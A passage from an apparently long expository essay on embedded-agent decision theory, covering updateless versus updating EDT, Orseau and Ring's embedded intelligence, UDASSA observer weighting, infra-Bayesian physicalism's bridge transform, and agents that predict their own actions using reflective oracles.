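| Counterfactual mugging, coin not yet tossed at commitment | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
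| Omega's coin and the purple star | Saves humanity | Saves humanity | Destroys humanity |
| One Button Per World | Presses | Presses | Refuses |

Christiano's reason for not updating is that it leads to the same double counting that affects thirders who follow EDT. An agent thinks a mathematical statement has an even chance of being true and checks it on a calculator that is wrong 1% of the time. If the calculator displays "true", she should presumably accept odds of up to 99 to 1. But if she has many copies with their own calculators and cares about their total winnings, EDT leads her to accept longer odds. Updating on the display already gives her odds of 99 to 1. She then also reasons that 99 times as many copies will see this answer and make this bet if the statement is true than if it is false, so she is willing to bet at 9,801 to 1. If she had chosen a policy in advance, she would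 have counted the copies only once and accepted odds of only up to 99 to 1.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) accepts that an EDT agent should commit to a better policy whenever she gets the chance. If she never had the chance, DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to act as though she had. The display makes one world more likely, and that world also contains more copies whose bets match hers, so she may count both facts. Such bets can produce sure losses, but only from an earlier standpoint that she never occupied. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* adds that an earlier self might gain from her taking one box, but this doesn't make it a gain for the self who is choosing.

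In the comments on DiGiovanni's 2024 post, Dai objected that agents who can modify themselves will often make themselves updateless, and their successors will inherit the change, so nearly all agents will eventually be updateless. That would be strange if updating were correct. DiGiovanni answered that those agents' predecessors bound them to be updateless, while we have no such predecessors. Dai then asked which prior a person should adopt. Someone who resolves today to become updateless will use today's probabilities, but they would have used different ones if they had thought of it at fifteen, and it seems to be an accident that they didn't. DiGiovanni thinks there is no mistake to correct, because the fifteen-year-old's standpoint isn't the person's own.

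Dai's question has no obvious answer, and it affects how far commitment can replace naturalized induction. An agent who chooses her policy from an earlier standpoint has less to rule out, but her policy also reflects less of what she knows. Meacham's objection to rules that work only for agents who can bind themselves also applies here, since EDT's readiness to commit doesn't help an agent who first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed.

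An agent's commitment to its policy also has to last. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. An embedded agent binds itself by arranging physical things so that some future process will follow its policy. To do this, the agent has to know which process that will be, and which events will count as that process's inputs and acts.

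## Formal theories that look for the agent in the world

An agent that binds its future self has to identify that self in the physical world, and several researchers have looked for a mathematical rule that would do this. The rule needs some starting information, such as the agent's source code or a description of its present experience, but giving it too much amounts to assuming the answer.

### An agent that its environment computes

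Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, did away with the separate machine that runs AIXI. In their theory the environment computes the agent along with everything else, and so determines how much time and memory the agent gets. Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and π_t its state at a later step t. The environment turns earlier states into π_t with probability ρ, u is utility, and g_t is a discount for later steps. The value of a history is

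V(π₁…π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π₁…π_{t−1}) × [g_t × u(π₁…π_t) + V(π₁…π_t)], summing over possible states π_t

The best agent is the initial program of at most ℓ bits with the highest V(π₁). The formula has no separate symbols for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly.

In one of their examples, the environment is a cellular automaton and the programmers fill in a square of ℓ cells. The agent's "heart" is a certain pattern in the square, and utility is 1 for each step that it survives. Small patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial program may have to learn to avoid them.

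This agent never has to find itself, because the programmers choose its program and know which cells they are filling in. Their utility function identifies the heart. Orseau and Ring accept that whoever writes the initial program makes the real choice, and they leave "Who is the agent?" as an open question. Their rule amounts to choosing a whole program in advance. If a predictor in the environment will read the program, the programmers should write one that takes only the opaque box. But the rule doesn't help an agent that already exists and has to work out which cells it is. Kosoy told Filan that the approach had problems and didn't really take off.

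### Weighting observers by how hard they are to find

Wei Dai had proposed a more direct answer on the everything-list in the 1990s. *possibilities for I and Q* (Dai 1998) compares ways of assigning probabilities to "observer-instants", or single moments of experience. If each instant gets the prior of its world, simple worlds that just count upwards dominate because they contain so many instants. Dividing that prior by the number of instants in the world avoids this, but makes the answer depend heavily on what counts as an observer. Dai thought the answer would be less sensitive to that choice if Solomonoff's prior were applied directly to strings that describe observer-instants.

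The theory later became known as UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is Solomonoff's weighting of strings. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains that, under the absolute self-selection assumption, an observer reasons as if her present moment were drawn at random from all such moments.

Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, describes how Dai's method connects observers to worlds. Suppose an n-bit program generates a universe, and an m-bit "interpretation program" reads that universe and prints a formal description of the observer's moment. The universe then contributes a weight of

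2^−(n + m)

to that moment. Finney estimates that about 300 bits are enough to pick out a brain-sized region of the visible universe, and that the whole interpretation program might take fewer than 1,000. The description it prints would run to gigabytes. In a crystal, by contrast, no short program could find the moment, so the interpretation program would have to contain the entire description. The crystal would therefore contribute almost nothing, which answers the triviality arguments in the same way as a limit on the length of mappings.

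The factor 2^−m serves as P(b | w), the probability of a bridge rule given the physics. Suppose that in Oesterheld's five worlds, the shortest program that finds an agent observing x is 940 bits long in world 4, 943 in world 5, and 960 for the borderline process in world 3. World 4 then has a posterior of about 0.89, world 5 about 0.11, and world 3 less than one in a million, without anyone having to decide whether the borderline process is an agent.

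This works only if x is long enough. A very short program could print the word "red" without reading the world, and all five worlds would then roughly keep their priors. The agent therefore needs a detailed formal description of her experience before she starts. Finney imagines scanning the brain of someone who is eating chocolate ice cream and listening to Beethoven's Fifth, then extracting the relevant pattern. The contents of memory might be enough for a computer, but choosing the pattern for a person requires a theory of which physical patterns amount to which experiences.

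Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and small differences in length can change what the agent should do. In One Button Per World, the agent should press only if world 2 has less than 1/50 of world 1's weight. Since 2^−5 is above 1/50 and 2^−6 is below it, she should press if finding her takes at least six more bits in world 2 than in world 1. A change of language could easily add or remove six bits.

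Finney also found the odd consequence that large, slow brains count for more than small, fast ones because they are easier to find. Moving one's mind to a tiny, fast computer might therefore be like taking a large risk of death. Finney was inclined to accept this conclusion. A bigger difficulty is that if quantum mechanics describes a vast branching multiverse, the address of one brain might be longer than the description of its experience, in which case ordinary physics would contribute no more than a crystal does.

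Dai gave up the theory in 2007, for reasons reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. In Dai's thought experiment, a mad scientist has uploaded someone's mind to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 duplicates of the mind. Every copy must then guess whether the die landed on 0, and a correct guess wins support for the person's family. Under the self-selection assumption, each copy should give 0 a probability of 0.91, since 91 of the 100 copies across the ten outcomes exist in that one. But "no" helps the family in nine outcomes out of ten, so Dai would answer "no". Dai concluded that decisions should depend on the weight of the outcomes rather than the weight of the observer.

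A commenter replied that UDASSA may not give 0.91, because specifying one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, which would cancel the effect of the copying. That may fix the probability in this case, but Dai also objected that there are infinitely many universal machines and no reason to prefer one. Dai's later updateless theory does not require an objective weighting of observers.

### Choosing by the worst case

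Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, starts from the agent's source code instead of a description of its experience. It builds on their earlier theory of infra-Bayesianism, which is for agents whose hypotheses can't include the true world. Embedded agents have this problem because they are smaller than their worlds. An agent also has it when she faces a predictor that simulates her, because she can't simulate the predictor in turn.

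An infra-Bayesian agent has a set K of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. She chooses the act whose worst expected utility is highest:

max over acts a of min over P in K of Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a pattern it could learn, but it knows nothing about the bits on odd days. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If only a third of them are 1s, none of its hypotheses is right, and it may fail to learn the even bits as well. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid assuming anything about the odd bits and still learn the pattern in the even ones.

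Suppose a bet pays 3 if the next odd bit is 1 and costs 2 if it is 0. The Bayesian expects to gain 0.5 and accepts. If the infra-Bayesian's set allows any probability of a 1 between 1/3 and 2/3, the worst case is 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 2 = −1/3, so she declines. As long as the true distribution is in her set, she is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as the worst case she calculated. Averaging the set into one distribution would lose this guarantee.

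### The bridge transform

A physicalist hypothesis covers mathematics as well as physics. It is a set of joint distributions over possible physical states and "computational universes". A computational universe lists an output for every program under consideration. The agent doesn't know all the true outputs, so she considers many such lists, most of them wrong.

The bridge transform then works out which programs a world runs. It adds a third element, S, the set of computational universes that the physical world doesn't distinguish between. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every member of S gives 63, the world runs that computation. If one member gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody in that world has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

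To decide which sets S are possible, the transform applies a test:

1. Take a candidate distribution over computational universes, sets S and physical states, in which the computational universe always belongs to S.
2. Change the computational universe in any way, leaving S and the physical state alone.
3. Discard the cases in which the new computational universe is outside S.
4. Check that the hypothesis allows the resulting distribution over computational universes and physical states.

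The candidate must pass for every possible change, because if the physical world doesn't distinguish two outputs, swapping one for the other should never produce a combination that the hypothesis forbids.

For example, suppose the only program is the agent's own decision on seeing x, which outputs either "press" or "refrain". In the machine world, a robot presses a button if and only if the program outputs "press". In the rock world, a rock sits beside the button, which stays unpressed whatever the program outputs. The agent leaves the probability of each output completely open. S contains only the program's actual output if the program is running, and both outputs if it isn't.

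| Candidate | Combination after changing the output | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine world: button pressed, program not running | "Refrain" with the button pressed | No |
| Machine world: button pressed, program running | None, since the new output is outside S | Yes |
| Rock world: button unpressed, program not running | "Press" with the button unpressed | Yes |
| Rock world: button unpressed, program running | None, since the new output is outside S | Yes |

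The program must therefore be running in the machine world, but it may or may not be running in the rock world. This improves on a fixed bridge rule because no one had to label the robot as the agent.

The transform can also handle unreliable machines. Suppose the robot presses the button with probability 0.9 if the program outputs "press" and 0.2 if it outputs "refrain". The overlap between these cases is 0.2 for a pressed button and 0.1 for an unpressed one, so the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.3, and the probability that it is running is at least 0.7. An output of "press" also raises the chance that the robot presses by 0.7, which is the quantity d that an updateless agent needs in One Button Per World. The transform thus makes precise the idea that finding an instance of a program means finding something that depends on its output.

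The hypothesis must already include that dependence. Suppose the world is a cellular automaton, and let T be the program that calculates whether the cell representing the button ends up pressed. The physical state depends on T's output. If the agent knows that T's output always matches her own program's, the transform shows that both programs are running. If she hasn't worked this out, her hypothesis allows her program to return "refrain" while the button is pressed. Changing her program's output then produces nothing that the hypothesis rules out, so according to the transform her program may not be running at all. The physics is the same in both cases, but she finds herself in the automaton only if she already knows how its behaviour would differ if her program returned something else. Dai left that knowledge to a "mathematical intuition".

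### Why one distribution isn't enough

Suppose an ordinary Bayesian agent in the rock world gives "press" and "refrain" a probability of 1/2 each. If her program isn't running, S contains both outputs, so the test allows every "refrain" to become "press", which would give "press" a probability of 1. Her only distribution gives it 1/2, so the candidate fails and the rock must be running her program. The same happens with any other definite probability and any other program, so every program is always running, as under Putnam's mapping.

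An agent who leaves the probability open avoids this, because her set of distributions already includes one in which "press" is certain. She therefore can't have a definite probability for what her own program will do. Isaac Levi reached a similar conclusion about deliberation for different reasons.

Kosoy and Appel considered whether it is an objective fact which programs a world runs. A program whose output the agent already knows counts as running, so the answer seems to depend on her knowledge. They suggest that it may still be objective, because the agent is part of the world and her knowledge is physically in it. But they don't prove that two agents with different hypotheses would have to agree about which programs the world runs, and Oesterheld's doubt was about such agents.

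### How a physicalist agent chooses

The agent knows her source code. In a given world, a history of acts and observations counts as one she has really lived if the world runs her code on every earlier stage of that history. The theory uses losses instead of utilities, so the worst case is a maximum:

Loss(π) = max of E[L(c, S)]

Here c is the computational universe and L is the loss. The maximum is over the transformed distributions in which the agent's code follows policy π on every history the agent has actually experienced.

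Ogren describes this as functional decision theory. As in that theory, the agent can ignore any world that never runs her code. A world that runs her code on every possible history also has little influence on her choice, because everything happens in it whatever her policy is.

But she isn't fully updateless. An agent following Dai's theory would choose her program's output on every input, including inputs to copies that someone started with false memories. Kosoy and Appel limit their agent to histories the world has really run, since she can't learn anything unless she can trust her memory. They consider this part of the definition tentative.

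### The monotonicity problem

The last row of the table, in which the rock may be running the program, is a problem. Whenever the original transform allows that a program isn't running, it also allows that it is. Kosoy and Appel wanted this because a closer look at a world might reveal a computation that a rough description missed.

Combined with choice by the worst case, it restricts what the agent can want. If she doesn't want some program to run, the worst case is that it is already running whatever she does, so her dislike can't guide her choice. The theory therefore makes sense only for an agent whose loss never goes up when more programs run. For such an agent, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering can never make things worse. A selfish agent must regard death as the worst outcome, and in the original version she cares only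 about her best-off copy.

Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggested that perfect physicalists might have to accept these constraints, while humans, who aren't perfect physicalists, don't. They also considered that the formalism might be flawed. One remedy was to keep only the distributions in which as little as possible is running, but they expected this to make the agent worse at learning.

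Ogren's post, which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, develops that remedy as the "conservative" bridge transform. It starts from the distributions with the largest sets S and adds back only what consistency requires. With this transform, the program is definitely not running in the rock world, and an agent can dislike a computation and act to prevent it.

The drawback is that learning more can reverse the result. Suppose the agent in the rock world finds out that her program outputs "press". Her hypothesis now contains only that output, so the conservative transform includes the program among those that are running, which it had previously ruled out. Under the original transform, a more precise hypothesis never adds possibilities. Ogren gives a two-element example with the same structure and notes that in a state of total ignorance, the conservative transform leads to the confident conclusion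 that computation and physics are unconnected.

Total ignorance seems a poor reason to be certain that a program isn't running, though one might defend the reversal by saying that something must have computed the output for the agent to learn it. Ogren regards the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Nobody had yet proved that a physicalist agent would learn to do well.

### Agents that predict their own actions

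*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, takes an evidential approach that starts from the agent's history. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that includes both the agent's policy and the environment, and assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates on both, then considers an act by conditioning on it, as an action-evidential agent does.

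This lets the agent learn how similar others are to it. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, with payoffs of up to $1,001,000, and considers two universes equally likely. In the first, the other player always makes the same choice as the agent. In the second, the other player tosses a fair coin. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to its own cooperation in both universes. The other player then has a 0.75 probability of cooperating if the agent cooperates and 0.25 if it defects. Considering only the present round, the agent expects $750,000 from cooperating and $251,000 from defecting, so it cooperates.

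If the two players' choices match for ten rounds, the first universe becomes 1,024 times as probable as the second. A single mismatch rules out the first universe, and the agent then defects. The agent needs only correlations it can observe, not a graph of logical dependence.

A preference for short programs also favours universes whose agents are alike. Two unrelated agents might take 1,000 bits each to describe, or 2,000 in all. Describing one agent and adding a 20-bit instruction to run the program again takes 1,020 bits, so the universe with two copies starts with 2^980 times as much weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under Solomonoff's prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They take this as support for evidential reasoning. The result shows that an agent with this prior will expect others to resemble it, but a defender of CDT can accept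 that prediction and still deny that it should guide choice.

### Reflective oracles and embedded equilibria

These agents learn reliably only if the true universe is among their hypotheses, a condition called a "grain of truth". This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains the agent. For example, AIXI's hypotheses can't include a world containing another AIXI.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, get around this. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program can consult the same oracle. A program could create a contradiction by asking whether it will probably output 1 and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is the borderline.

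With a reflective oracle, a universe can contain agents that predict one another and still be one of the hypotheses those agents consider. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in this setting, their universal agents have a grain of truth and the agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities. No real computer has a reflective oracle, so the result describes an ideal, as Solomonoff induction does.

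They also define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents, drawing partly on Spohn's dependency equilibria. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given how similar the agents really are. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy is best given that agent's own beliefs, including beliefs about similarity. They prove that agents with a grain of truth end up arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium.

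The predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only for the history that the agents actually live through, which need not include acts they have stopped taking. For example, two similar agents could each always defect because they believe that cooperating would get them exploited, and nothing they saw would then correct that belief.

### Whether predicting one's actions finds the agent

The universes contain the agent in the sense that they predict its actions. But the theory defines a universe as producing a sequence of actions and percepts that are already ordered and labelled. The agent tests a universe by comparing this sequence with its own history, much as AIXI compares a program's output with its observations. The theory still has an interface, although the agent's actions are now on the same side of the boundary as its percepts.

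Emmy, the embedded agent with a cellular automaton for a world model, can't use that model directly in this theory. She needs a longer program that runs the automaton, finds the cells that make up her acts and percepts, and prints them in sequence. The last two steps are a bridge hypothesis. Solomonoff's prior penalises the bridge hypothesis for its length, as UDASSA does, so Emmy may well learn a good one without being given it. She can do this only because she has already been told which data are her percepts and which are her acts. Kosoy's towel example still applies, since a clause about all the pixels going black is as short as before.

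Self-prediction helps with AIXI's failure to recognise its own hardware. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that damage to a certain computer changes what it will do next. AIXI can't learn this way because it treats its future actions as free choices and doesn't predict them.

### What EDT and CDT could borrow

Meulemans and colleagues' agents already follow EDT, so an EDT agent can use their method unchanged if she has the labelled history. A CDT agent can't, because she needs a causal graph as well as a joint distribution over acts and percepts.

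The bridge transform is harder to use with EDT. An evidential agent with a single joint distribution, including probabilities for her own acts, would find that every world runs every program. Her observation would have a likelihood of 1 in every world, so she would never learn anything about which world she is in. If she switched to sets of distributions, she would get a range instead of a single likelihood. For the unreliable robot, the range is 0.7 to 1, which is enough to settle One Button Per World because all of it is above 1/50. For the rock under the original transform, the range is 0 to 1, which settles nothing unless she also chooses by the worst case, and by then she would have given up ordinary expected utility.

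CDT has a further problem with the transform. Ogren explains that physicalism is about whether a computation happens anywhere in the universe, in any way. But a CDT agent has to intervene on a particular physical event, so it needs to know where the computation happens. Ogren adds that a causal version of the theory would need an account of time or causation, which the present theory doesn't use.

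UDASSA is the easiest of these theories to use in a decision theory. Its interpretation program picks out a place and time and translates what happens there, so a CDT agent can use it to identify which event to change. It also gives an EDT agent the weights she needs, provided the description includes her act as well as her observation. CDT and EDT would both then depend on the choice of programming language, as UDASSA does.
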